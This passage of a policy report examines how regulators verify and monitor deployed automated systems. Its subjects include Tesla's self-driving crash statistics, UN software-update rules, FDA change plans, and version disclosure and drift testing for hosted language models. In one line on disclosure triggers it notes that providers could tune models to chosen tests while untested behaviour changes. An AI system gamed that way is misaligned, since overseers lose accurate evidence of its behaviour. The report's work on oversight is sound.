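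Road type also matters, because owners use the system more on highways. The same file contains the data needed to calculate the effect. The table covers January to October 2025 and compares the system with newer Teslas that people were driving themselves.

| Type of road | Share of miles, system on | Share of miles, person driving | Airbag crashes per million miles, system on | Airbag crashes per million miles, person driving |
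|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Main road | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Busy town street | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Across all roads, the crash rate with a person driving is about 2.5 times the rate with the system on. If the system had driven the same mix of roads as people did, with its crash rate on each type unchanged, its overall rate would have been 0.26 and the ratio would have been 1.9. That difference is still substantial and in Tesla's favour, and the system had a lower crash rate than people on every type of road.

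The difference may have causes other than the software. Tesla states in the file that it could not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that readers should not treat the results as "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Drivers also choose when to use the system. If someone switches it off before a confusing junction in heavy rain, the riskiest part of the trip counts as driving without it.

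Takeovers have a similar effect. When a driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, the mile still counts as crash-free for the system. If the driver crashes anyway, whether the crash counts against the system depends on when the driver took over. Tesla attributes a crash to the system if it was on at any point in the last five seconds, which Tesla says allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and react. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control eight seconds before a crash, Tesla's method counts the crash under manual driving.

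Only Tesla has the records to count the crashes that fall between five and 30 seconds. It counted 382 airbag crashes with the system on in the 2025 data, and another 100 would raise the system's rate from 0.20 to 0.25. A longer window would also bring in crashes that had nothing to do with the system, so it would be best to publish the results for both windows.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure the driver and the system together. It could show that drivers who use the system crash less, but not that the system could drive safely alone.

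Tesla also said the system could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the United States. According to Reuters, that estimate assumes that Teslas using the system replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

Mismatched comparisons can also make Tesla look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles. A human driver would have had about four over that distance, based on Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h almost instantly, whereas companies have to tell NHTSA about gentler contacts if they cause enough damage. If the 14 crashes include some of those contacts, the comparison exaggerates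 the robotaxis' crash rate relative to that of human drivers.

### What Tesla sent to European authorities

Tesla gave the American figures to regulators who were deciding whether to approve the system. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), Tesla sent the Dutch approval authority, RDW, a link to its safety report in November 2024 and told it that more use of the system "leads to safer roads". RDW approved the system in April 2026. Soon afterwards, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators slides containing the seven-times claim and the 32,000-lives figure.

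RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and carries out its own tests on tracks and public roads. It also said it had "validated, tested and audited" all the data that Tesla collected during testing. It did not say what those data measured. A Swedish official said the agency looks beyond headline figures. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions in May or June.

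Other countries may have given the American figures more weight. A Greek regulator explained the country's plan to approve the system by citing data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a very significant drop in accidents. The Greek ministry would not say whether the data were Tesla's. When Tesla owners wrote to Norway's road administration in support of the system, it replied that the company had produced its figures itself and that they were hard to relate to official accident statistics.

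According to EVWire, RDW itself reviewed 1.8 million kilometres of data and carried out more than 1,000 test runs. But Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret* that RDW would not explain how it had evaluated the system or why it considered it safe, because that would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether RDW avoided the errors in Tesla's statistics.

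In the file for regulators, Tesla describes an audit with RDW, lasting several months, of its North American crash data. The audit included checks on whether the system had been on, whether any crash appeared twice, and whether the vehicles' data confirmed each crash. These checks are useful for the crashes on Tesla's list, but they would not reveal a crash whose data never reached Tesla. RDW would have needed police or insurance records to find such a crash.

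Tesla had much less data from Europe. It reported that its own engineers had driven more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision due to the system's performance. Over that distance, newer Teslas in North America with a person driving would be expected to have about 0.4 airbag crashes, so zero was the most likely result whether or not the system helped.

Seven researchers who reviewed Tesla's European studies for Reuters agreed that the studies covered too few miles to compare crash rates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They also objected that Tesla had compared trained engineers using Full Self-Driving with ordinary owners driving themselves. All seven said the studies provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

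### Waymo's published comparisons

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, so its crash rates do not depend on a driver taking over. According to Reuters, Waymo compares these rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods its cars use, and counts crashes of the same severity for both groups. It also discusses weaknesses in its data and publishes in peer-reviewed journals with outside researchers.

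A 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The data on Waymo's crashes came from the company's reports to NHTSA, and the human rates came from police crash records and official estimates of distance driven. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 39 to 99 per cent fewer. The cars also had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

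Police records make it difficult to compare driverless taxis with human drivers, because a taxi company has to report minor injuries that human drivers may never mention to the police. If the police miss 32 per cent of injury crashes, the true human rate is almost one and a half times the recorded one, and using the recorded rate makes the taxis look worse by comparison than they are. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how many crashes go unrecorded, which may not fit every city.

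Insurance claims avoid some of these problems, since the person who was hit has a reason to claim whether or not the car detected the collision. In 2024 a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. When the comparison was limited to drivers of recent car models, the figures were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer vehicles explained little of the difference.

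This is much stronger evidence than Tesla's headline claim. Outsiders can repeat the calculations using Waymo's crash reports on NHTSA's website and the mileage Waymo publishes, but they still depend on Waymo for that mileage and for a complete list of crashes. Peer reviewers judge the method and the reasoning, but they do not normally search a company's raw recordings for crashes it left out. Neither study could settle whether the cars prevent deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even 56.7 million miles at that rate would produce fewer than one death on average.

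### Warning signs short of a crash

Because crashes are rare, researchers look for more frequent events that might predict them. Perren and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as collisions per million miles, from leading indicators, such as near misses or running red lights. Leading indicators give an authority far more data. But Perren and colleagues cautioned that nobody had yet established how closely these indicators correlate with risk in automated vehicles, and that nobody could until the vehicles were on the road.

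Tesla had too few miles in Europe to compare crashes, so it instead measured honking, use of indicator lights, hard acceleration and braking, sharp cornering and automatic emergency braking. The researchers quoted by Claims Journal thought honking and use of indicator lights were poor guides to danger. They considered hard braking a better guide, although its relation to crashes was not well established either.

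Some of these measures may also make software look safer than it is. Engineers can train a system to drive smoothly and always signal, which improves its scores without making it any better at detecting a child behind a parked van. Counts of automatic emergency braking can also miss failures. If the braking relies on the same cameras as the driving system, there will be no emergency braking before a collision with an object that neither system recognises.

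Distance to the vehicle ahead was the better of the two indicators in the European Commission's research of October 2026, with a score of 0.883 according to GlobalAutoRegs. An alarm with that score could catch 80 per cent of crashes but also go off in 20 per cent of normal driving. If the invented fleet checked such an alarm once per kilometre over 300 million kilometres with 75 crashes, the alarm would give 60 correct warnings and about 60 million false ones. A stricter alarm that went off in only one normal kilometre in 1,000 would still give 300,000 false warnings, and it might catch only about six of the crashes.

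An authority therefore can't use these indicators to choose individual dangerous moments to investigate. They could be more useful as totals. If a fleet starts following other vehicles too closely twice as often per kilometre, that will be obvious long before there are enough crashes to show a difference.

The score also depends on when the researchers take the measurement. One second before a rear-end collision, the gap between the cars is bound to be small, so the indicator works well but comes too late to give much warning. And the distance to the vehicle ahead has little to do with whether the car will brush a cyclist from the side.

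The data came from human drivers, who may follow too closely because they are distracted or in a hurry. An automated car that reacts faster might follow at the same distance with less risk. One that keeps a generous distance might still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. The Commission plans to test the indicators on more datasets and in the field. Until someone has compared the indicators with crashes involving automated vehicles, a good score on a leading indicator is weak evidence that a system is safe. A sudden change in an indicator is still a good reason to look at the raw records.

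## Knowing which version is running

When a fleet's crash rate or following distance suddenly changes, new software is an obvious possible cause. The invented fleet had 20 crashes before its June update and 40 after it, over equal distances. If the update had made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, but bad weather in the second half of the year might. If the manufacturer had updated half the cars in July and the rest in October, the authority could have compared the two groups over the same three months, in the same weather. It would have needed to know which version each car had on each day, and how far the cars drove on each version.

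A crash report also has to show whether the car was in its approved configuration of software, hardware and settings, which the make and model alone don't establish. If it was, the crash is evidence about the system that the authority examined, and the authority may have to reconsider its approval. If the car was running something else, the authority first needs to find out how that software got there.

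### The audited update process

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates to cars, lorries, buses, trailers and tractors. The European Union requires compliance with it for whole-vehicle approval. Under the original text (available as Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*), a change to settings counts as an update, so a manufacturer that changes only a setting, such as how close the car may come to a cyclist, must still follow the rules.

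The process starts with an audit of the manufacturer. The manufacturer describes its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates, and signs a declaration that they comply with the regulation. It then has to satisfy an approval authority or a testing body that they do. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency interviews people as well as reading the documents, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

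If the manufacturer passes, it receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check the manufacturer's compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. If the certificate expires without being withdrawn, vehicle types that are already approved stay approved.

Next, the manufacturer applies for approval of a particular vehicle type. The authority or testing body tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the protections described in the documents. For example, if an update fails halfway, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

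### The identification number and the register

The regulation links software to approvals through an identification number called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation. The R79SWIN covers software that affects compliance with Regulation 79 on steering, and the R157SWIN covers software that affects compliance with Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. The manufacturer chooses the number, and an inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port. Under the original text, a manufacturer could also keep the number off the vehicle if it declared the software versions to the authority and updated the declaration with each new version.

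Two cars with the same RXSWIN may be running different software. The manufacturer has to change the number when an update leads to an extended or new approval, but can keep the same number if it decides that an update does not affect the approval.

An authority needs the manufacturer's register to tell software versions apart. For every RXSWIN, the manufacturer must record all the relevant software before and after each update, including its version and "integrity validation data". This data can be hash values, like the fingerprints in a tamper-evident log.

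Suppose an inspector reads the number A7 from a car. The register lists two versions under A7: version 4.1 with the fingerprint 9d3c and version 4.2 with the fingerprint 51be. If the inspector calculates 51be from the software in the car, the car is running version 4.2. If the result is c204, the car is running software that the register does not list under A7. The owner may have modified it, an update may have gone wrong, or the manufacturer may have released a version without recording it.

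The inspector may have trouble getting that fingerprint. The original regulation requires the RXSWIN to be readable at the port, but not the fingerprint. Instead, it requires the manufacturer to have a process for comparing the installed software with the register. A car could display A7 while running something else, because the number is only a stored label. Remote attestation would be better evidence, if the car has the hardware for it.

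Some authorities may not be able to consult the register. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval have access, since the manufacturer appears to give the access details only to that authority. If they don't, an inspector in another country could read A7 from a car but would have to ask the approving authority what it meant.

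The rules on numbering are getting stricter. Amendments to Regulation 156 became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises one interpretation, under which a manufacturer that updates cars already on the road now needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during the update. The manufacturer can leave out a system only if it does not plan to update that system's software.

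Another proposal would add a software identification number to 13 UN regulations, including those on braking, steering and driver assistance. The UN working party discussed it in September 2026 and has more amendments to consider at its next session (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations*, 2026). The carmakers' association OICA had doubted that adding the number to each regulation would achieve much, and warned of circular references to Regulation 156 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2026). The change would at least put the number on the approval certificates, where an inspector could find it.

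### Who decides whether an update needs approval

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether the new software affects an approved system or adds, alters or enables a function. It must also consider whether the approval file needs changing and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. If it concludes that the approval is unaffected, it can release the update without seeking permission.

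If the manufacturer notifies the authority of a change, the authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for a further test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval.

It is fairly easy to tell whether old test results still apply to a brake controller, because engineers can trace what a changed line of code affects. It is much harder for a driving model that learned from data. Retraining the model on more examples of roundabouts may unintentionally change how it behaves at a pedestrian crossing. On a strict reading, no old test covers the retrained model until someone repeats it, while a looser reading would let a manufacturer repeat the tests itself, pass them all and conclude that nothing relevant has changed.

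The authority can check these decisions afterwards. The manufacturer must record the purpose of every update, which approved systems the update affects and whether it sought approval. The authority must go beyond auditing procedures and periodically review the manufacturer's decisions, particularly those not to notify it of an update. It may do so by sampling.

A small sample can still miss every update that required notification. Suppose a manufacturer releases 70 updates in three years without notifying the authority, though three of them required notification. An authority that reviews ten at random has only a 37 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to review 44.

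It would do better to start with updates to the driving software and compare the manufacturer's records with its notices to car owners. Under the regulation, owners must be able to learn of changes to the car's functions before they install an update. If the manufacturer tells owners that the car will turn across traffic more confidently, but its internal record lists no change to the driving system, it needs to explain the discrepancy.

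Responsibility can also be split between two authorities. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the manufacturer's update process and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. It proposed that the same authority do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain replied that an update process covers the manufacturer's whole organisation, and that the change would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities. It suggested that the authorities exchange information instead. That could work, but if the manufacturer chose not to notify the authority that approved the vehicle, that authority would still depend on the other authority's audit.

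The Dutch authority, RDW, pays closer attention to updates when it approves new technology through an exemption from existing rules. Its list of work after such an approval includes an assessment of the impact of software updates, as well as monitoring requirements specific to the exemption.

### Changes authorised in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise some future changes to a medical device when it authorises the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits, both separately and together. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For any other change, the manufacturer first decides whether the change is significant enough to need a new application, much as a carmaker does under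 Regulation 156.

For example, a program might find 92 per cent of tumours in a fixed set of 500 scans with known tumours. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for new scanners and release the new version to hospitals only if that version still finds at least 92 per cent. A version that looks for a different disease would be outside the plan, however well it performs.

This arrangement lets a manufacturer improve its software quickly, and the FDA knows in advance what may change and what standard the changes must meet. But a version that falls short of the standard can pass the test by chance. A version that really finds only 91 per cent of tumours has about a one in four chance of scoring 92 per cent or more on 500 scans. If the manufacturer tries several such versions and releases the first to pass, it will probably release one that is slightly worse than the plan allows.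 An independent body could prevent this by keeping the test scans and counting the attempts.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count. This resembles the American plan, except that most providers of listed systems assess themselves. The same company can therefore write the list of planned changes, decide whether an update is on it, and carry out any new assessment.

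Ferrario's example of hospital software that ranks emergency patients shows how hard it can be to decide whether a change is substantial. During a month of overnight retraining, the provider also constrained the software to reduce differences between age groups and added a feature that explained its decisions. The software's accuracy stayed stable, and the provider insisted it was the same system. Clinicians noticed that the explanations for different patients had become uninformative, and many wanted a full new assessment.

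Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it has the same function, comes with the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and meets them to the same degree. By this test, the hospital probably has a new system, unless the provider had planned for the changes. The test is clearer than the Act's definition, but taken literally, even an improvement in accuracy would create a new system, so an authority would have to decide how much variation to tolerate. The hospital's own engineers had also modified the software. Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so the hospital might have become responsible for the system without realising.

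### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

The Dutch proposal of October 2026 to exempt model updates from re-approval would have carmakers run an AI management system alongside their systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the AI management system would cover both development and monitoring in use, and draw on existing industry standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. Authorities would not need special test procedures for AI products.

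The proposal would get repairs onto the road sooner and save authorities from writing tests for each kind of AI, which might be out of date before they took effect. Re-approval may also add little safety if the authority mainly rereads the manufacturer's test results. Auditing how the manufacturer produces those results could be a better use of the authority's time.

But a good process can still produce a bad model. The invented manufacturer's crash rate doubled after the June update, even though the update might have followed every audited procedure. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a document on AI in vehicle safety systems that is hard to reconcile with the Dutch plan. It treats a retrained model as a new version of the system, which needs renewed validation, verification and assessment before release under Regulation 156. The two positions conflict only if an authority has to do the assessment,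 rather than the manufacturer.

The proposal could also make the RXSWIN much less useful. A manufacturer has to change that number when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If model updates never needed approval, the number could stay the same through every retraining, and an inspector could not use it to tell which model the car was running.

The American plan for medical devices offers a compromise. The FDA does not approve each retrained version either, but it has agreed to specific changes and a method for testing them. The Dutch system would regulate the organisation's processes rather than set technical requirements. An authority could combine the two by auditing the process and limiting what an update may change. To stay informed without delaying repairs, it could also require the manufacturer to send the fingerprint and release date of every new model, with a list of the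 cars that received it.

Any such rule is some way off. The UN group on AI has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### AI models on a company's servers

An inspector can connect a diagnostic reader to a car, but many AI models run only on a company's servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can retrain the model without changing its name. It can also change the hidden instructions that accompany each request, the filters that block certain answers, or the rules that determine which model handles a request.

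*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what companies disclose about these changes. It covers nine companies that provide their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which run models on their servers for customers (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

One person scored the providers on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary customer access. The questions included whether a customer can choose an exact version that will not change, how much notice the provider gives before retiring a model, and whether its changelog describes changes in behaviour. The maximum was 37 points, or 35 for the two providers without a comparable chatbot. Scores averaged 16.4 and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Meta's score may be low partly because its service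 was open only to some customers for part of the study.

The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals. All nine providers gave their models versioned names, and seven published numerical safety results. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the provider had evaluated.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a dated version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not link those two names to the dated version, so a customer cannot tell which results apply. Anthropic came closest to making this link. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released version, although some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. A customer still has to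 trust that Anthropic's servers are running the released version.

These findings concern what the public can verify. An authority with the power to demand records could learn more, and Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while announcing ten releases under it. If a hospital reported harmful advice from "deepseek-chat" without a date, an investigator would have ten releases to consider.

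Replicate, which hosts AI models, names each version by a hash of its contents. Someone who tests a model can record the hash and request the same version later, even after newer ones have appeared. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as proof that fixed versions are practical. It is good evidence, but the customer still relies on Replicate to run the version that matches the hash. Remote attestation could check that it does.

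The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Some hosts round a model's internal numbers to save memory, which can affect its answers, but only Together AI disclosed how much it rounded. Azure OpenAI adds content filters that OpenAI's own service does not have. A safety evaluation done on one host may therefore not apply to another.

Abraham and Bucknall had a co-author audit the evidence behind each score. This can catch errors but does not show how often two raters would disagree, so the scores would be more reliable if a second person had scored the providers independently. The published results are also inconsistent about how many of the nine providers document behaviour changes for each version. The number is four in the text but three in the code beside it. Correcting one provider's score by a point would change the average by only about 0.1. The finding that no provider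 allows the full check is more robust, because a single counterexample would refute it and Abraham and Bucknall searched for one.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change". A capability trigger would require a new full evaluation if an update shifted benchmark results or refusals of harmful requests beyond a set limit, or introduced a dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require updated documentation if the model's answers to a large set of prompts changed by more than a set amount. A component trigger would require the provider to log and disclose any change to parts such as the hidden instructions, filters or routing, even if nobody had measured an effect.

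The component trigger resembles the records that carmakers keep under Regulation 156. It is simple to apply because the provider does not have to judge whether a change matters. However, a company that revises its instructions every day would produce many entries. The trigger also depends on the provider's honesty, because outsiders cannot see most of the components.

The other two triggers depend on where the limits are set, and Abraham and Bucknall give only illustrative figures for these. Providers could also tune their models to the chosen tests while behaviour the tests don't cover changed. Rotating the tests or keeping some of them secret would make this harder.

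Outsiders can measure drift without seeing inside the system if they are allowed to test it. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict or might restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it, while the other five providers have broader bans on competing uses that a company could apply to an evaluator. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want conditional legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. The conditions could include publishing the method and notifying the provider.

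## Detecting that behaviour has changed

An approved system can start to behave differently because its software, its surroundings or the way people use it has changed. Suppose that cars in the invented fleet begin to hit more cyclists. The manufacturer may have installed a new driving model, which should appear in its register of versions. But the city may also have moved its cycle lanes, or owners who once used automation only on motorways may now use it in town. These last two changes don't alter the version number, and they leave every car in its approved configuration.

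The overall crash rate can rise substantially just because owners change where they use the system. For example, a system might have 0.1 crashes per million kilometres on motorways and 0.6 in town. If town driving makes up 20 per cent of the distance, the overall rate is 0.20. If that share rises to 40 per cent, the overall rate rises to 0.30, although the system drives as well as before on both kinds of road.

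Medical software can drift in much the same way. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in patients, imaging equipment, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as reasons a program's performance may decline. A program can become less accurate when a hospital replaces its scanners, even if the program itself hasn't changed.

The remedy depends on what caused the change, since reinstalling the old software won't help a car cope with a new cycle lane. But to detect the change, an authority needs methods that work whatever the cause.

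### A running total of reported crashes

A fleet with 60 reported crashes a year averages five a month, and chance will produce a month with nine or more about once every 15 months. An authority that investigated every such month would waste a lot of effort, while one that waited for the annual report could miss a real change for most of a year. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids both problems by adding up the excess crashes across several months. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), which adapts the method to patient data, traces the test to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page.

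The authority first decides what size of increase it wants to detect, here from five crashes a month to ten. It then calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely each month's count would be if the average were ten rather than five. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the logarithm of this ratio is x ln 2 − 5, where x is the count. The logarithm is positive when x is greater than 5 / ln 2, or about 7.2. Statisticians call this threshold the reference value. Each month, the authority subtracts 7.2 from the count and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. It investigates when the total passes a level chosen in advance, here 8.

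| Month | Reported crashes | Crashes minus 7.2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 11 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 12 | 4.8 | 13.2 |

The total passes 8 in the sixth month, which is the third month of higher counts. Without the floor at zero, the total would have been −6.6 after the three quiet months and only 1.8 in the sixth month. A manufacturer should not be able to use good months to offset later bad ones.

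A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection. With a level of 8 and a true average that stays at five, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 2⁸ = 256 months, or more than 21 years. If the true average doubles, the alarm comes after three or four months on average. A level of 4 would bring that alarm forward by a month or more, but the minimum average wait for a false alarm would fall to 16 months. Even at a level of 8, an authority that monitors 100 vehicle types might get a false alarm every few months.

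The expected count has to be proportional to the distance driven, or a manufacturer would set off the alarm just by selling more cars. In a month when the fleet drives 20 per cent further, the authority should expect six crashes and use a reference value of about 8.7.

The method in *CGR-CUSUM* avoids the need to choose the size of the increase in advance by estimating it from the ratio of observed to expected events since the suspected date of the change. For months four to six in the table, that ratio is 30 to 15, a doubling. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) describes a similar test for drugs and vaccines. That test dates each event by when the patient received the product, so the count for a given week is not final until a follow-up period has passed. Dates need the same care in crash reports, because a batch of old reports like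 the one Tesla sent to NHTSA would look like a sudden surge if an authority counted crashes by the date of the report.

### When reporting changes as well

A cumulative sum test can detect a change in the number of crashes reported, which may not match the change in the number that occurred. Suppose a fleet has five crashes a month and the manufacturer reports all of them. If crashes then double to ten but the manufacturer reports only half, it still reports five a month. The running total stays close to zero, and the test does not alert the authority to the increase.

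This could happen in practice, because a single update could cause both changes. If new software is worse at recognising cyclists, the car may hit more of them and also fail to register the contact. A false alarm is also possible. If a manufacturer repairs its crash detection and raises completeness from 50 to 100 per cent, its reported crashes will double and set off the alarm, even though the actual number of crashes has not changed.

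An authority therefore needs to estimate completeness separately for each period, for instance by capture-recapture. It could also run the same cumulative sum test on insurance claims, which don't depend on the car's sensors.

Adverse event reports on medical AI are a weaker basis for any such test. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of these reports for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the data was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. An increase in reports could easily reflect a change in how people fill in the forms.

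### Statistical tests for clinical AI

Hospitals can look for drift directly by comparing a program's recent data with data from before deployment. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should do this using formal tests with known error rates. Their argument covers only programs that predict or diagnose, not generative AI.

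Drift can be divided into three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their meaning doesn't, as when a hospital starts to treat older patients. In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the same input comes to mean something different, perhaps because a new guideline changes which patients doctors count as ill.

The tests that Dolin and colleagues propose answer different questions and need different data.

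| Question | Data needed | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Have the inputs changed? | Scans and patient details from before and after deployment | A change in what the same scan means |
| Has accuracy fallen by more than a set tolerance? | Confirmed diagnoses from both periods | A decline in a small group of patients |
| Is accuracy below a required minimum? | Recent confirmed diagnoses | A decline that stays above the minimum |
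| Have the errors moved to different patients? | Confirmed diagnoses and patient details from both periods | A gradual change, if there are few cases |

A hospital can compare inputs cheaply because it already has the scans, but any difference it finds may not matter much. Its patients may be older but no harder to diagnose, and a large hospital has so much data that even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. The other tests measure what the authority cares about, but they require confirmed diagnoses, which Dolin and colleagues describe as costly, late or unavailable.

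This shortage can make a decline slow to detect. Suppose a program found 92 per cent of tumours when the authority approved it and now finds 87 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the decline, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a hospital would need about 213 scans from patients who turned out to have a tumour. If seven in 1,000 scans come from such patients, the hospital would need to follow up about 30,000 patients, and some of the diagnoses would take a year or more to emerge.

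One way to deal with the shortage is to use a substitute for the true outcome, such as a billing code, a laboratory result or readmission within 30 days. Dolin and colleagues warn that these substitutes add noise and may themselves drift. Another is to choose the most informative cases for doctors to label. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has marked as normal. That seems particularly worthwhile where the software reports without a radiologist, since nobody would otherwise review those X-rays.

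Repeating a test also increases the risk of a false alarm. A hospital that runs one test a month at the usual 5 per cent level has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over a year in which nothing changes. Statisticians have procedures for controlling this risk, some of which Dolin and colleagues cite. Their position paper makes a persuasive case for formal testing, but hospitals would still have to find out how well the tests work on their own records.

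### How many medical AI tools have a monitoring plan

Dolin and colleagues state that only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from a review of the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. The reviewers found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in 62 of them (9.0 per cent). A surveillance plan need not include such a study, and a manufacturer may have a plan that the summary leaves out. The figure is good evidence that the public can seldom see how a manufacturer will monitor its device, but it does not show that the other 91 per cent of devices go unmonitored.

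More recent counts instead measure how many devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA's advance permission for certain updates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found such plans in 28 of 168 summaries from 2024, or 16.7 per cent. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported a study that found only 43 among 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. If both studies had counted the same thing, just 15 of the other 626 devices would have had a plan. That seems too few, so their definitions probably differ. A manufacturer can also have permission to update a device without a good method for noticing that it needs an update.

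Hospitals do some of the monitoring themselves. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1 per cent of American hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those had no continuous detection of drift. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) work at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice. Their paper, *State of the AI*, found few practical accounts of monitoring by others. The FDA has asked the public for strategies to detect drift in both inputs and outputs (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*).

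### Testing a hosted model from outside

Outsiders can check an AI model that runs on a company's servers more easily than a scanner or a car, because anyone with an account can send the model the same questions again. Such checks are useful because, as Abraham and Bucknall found, no provider they studied lets outsiders verify that the model answering them is the one the provider evaluated.

A single changed answer does not show that a model has changed, because language models choose their words partly at random. A two-sample test compares collections of answers instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked a model to continue each of 25 short Wikipedia passages about ten times. They compared pairs of continuations position by position and counted how often the tokens (words or parts of words) matched. If the model is the same, an answer from June should resemble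 an answer from March about as closely as two answers from March resemble each other. If the June answers resemble the March answers less than that, the model may have changed.

To find out whether the gap could be due to chance, the tester pools the March and June answers, splits them at random into two groups and measures the gap again, repeating the split perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a gap at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

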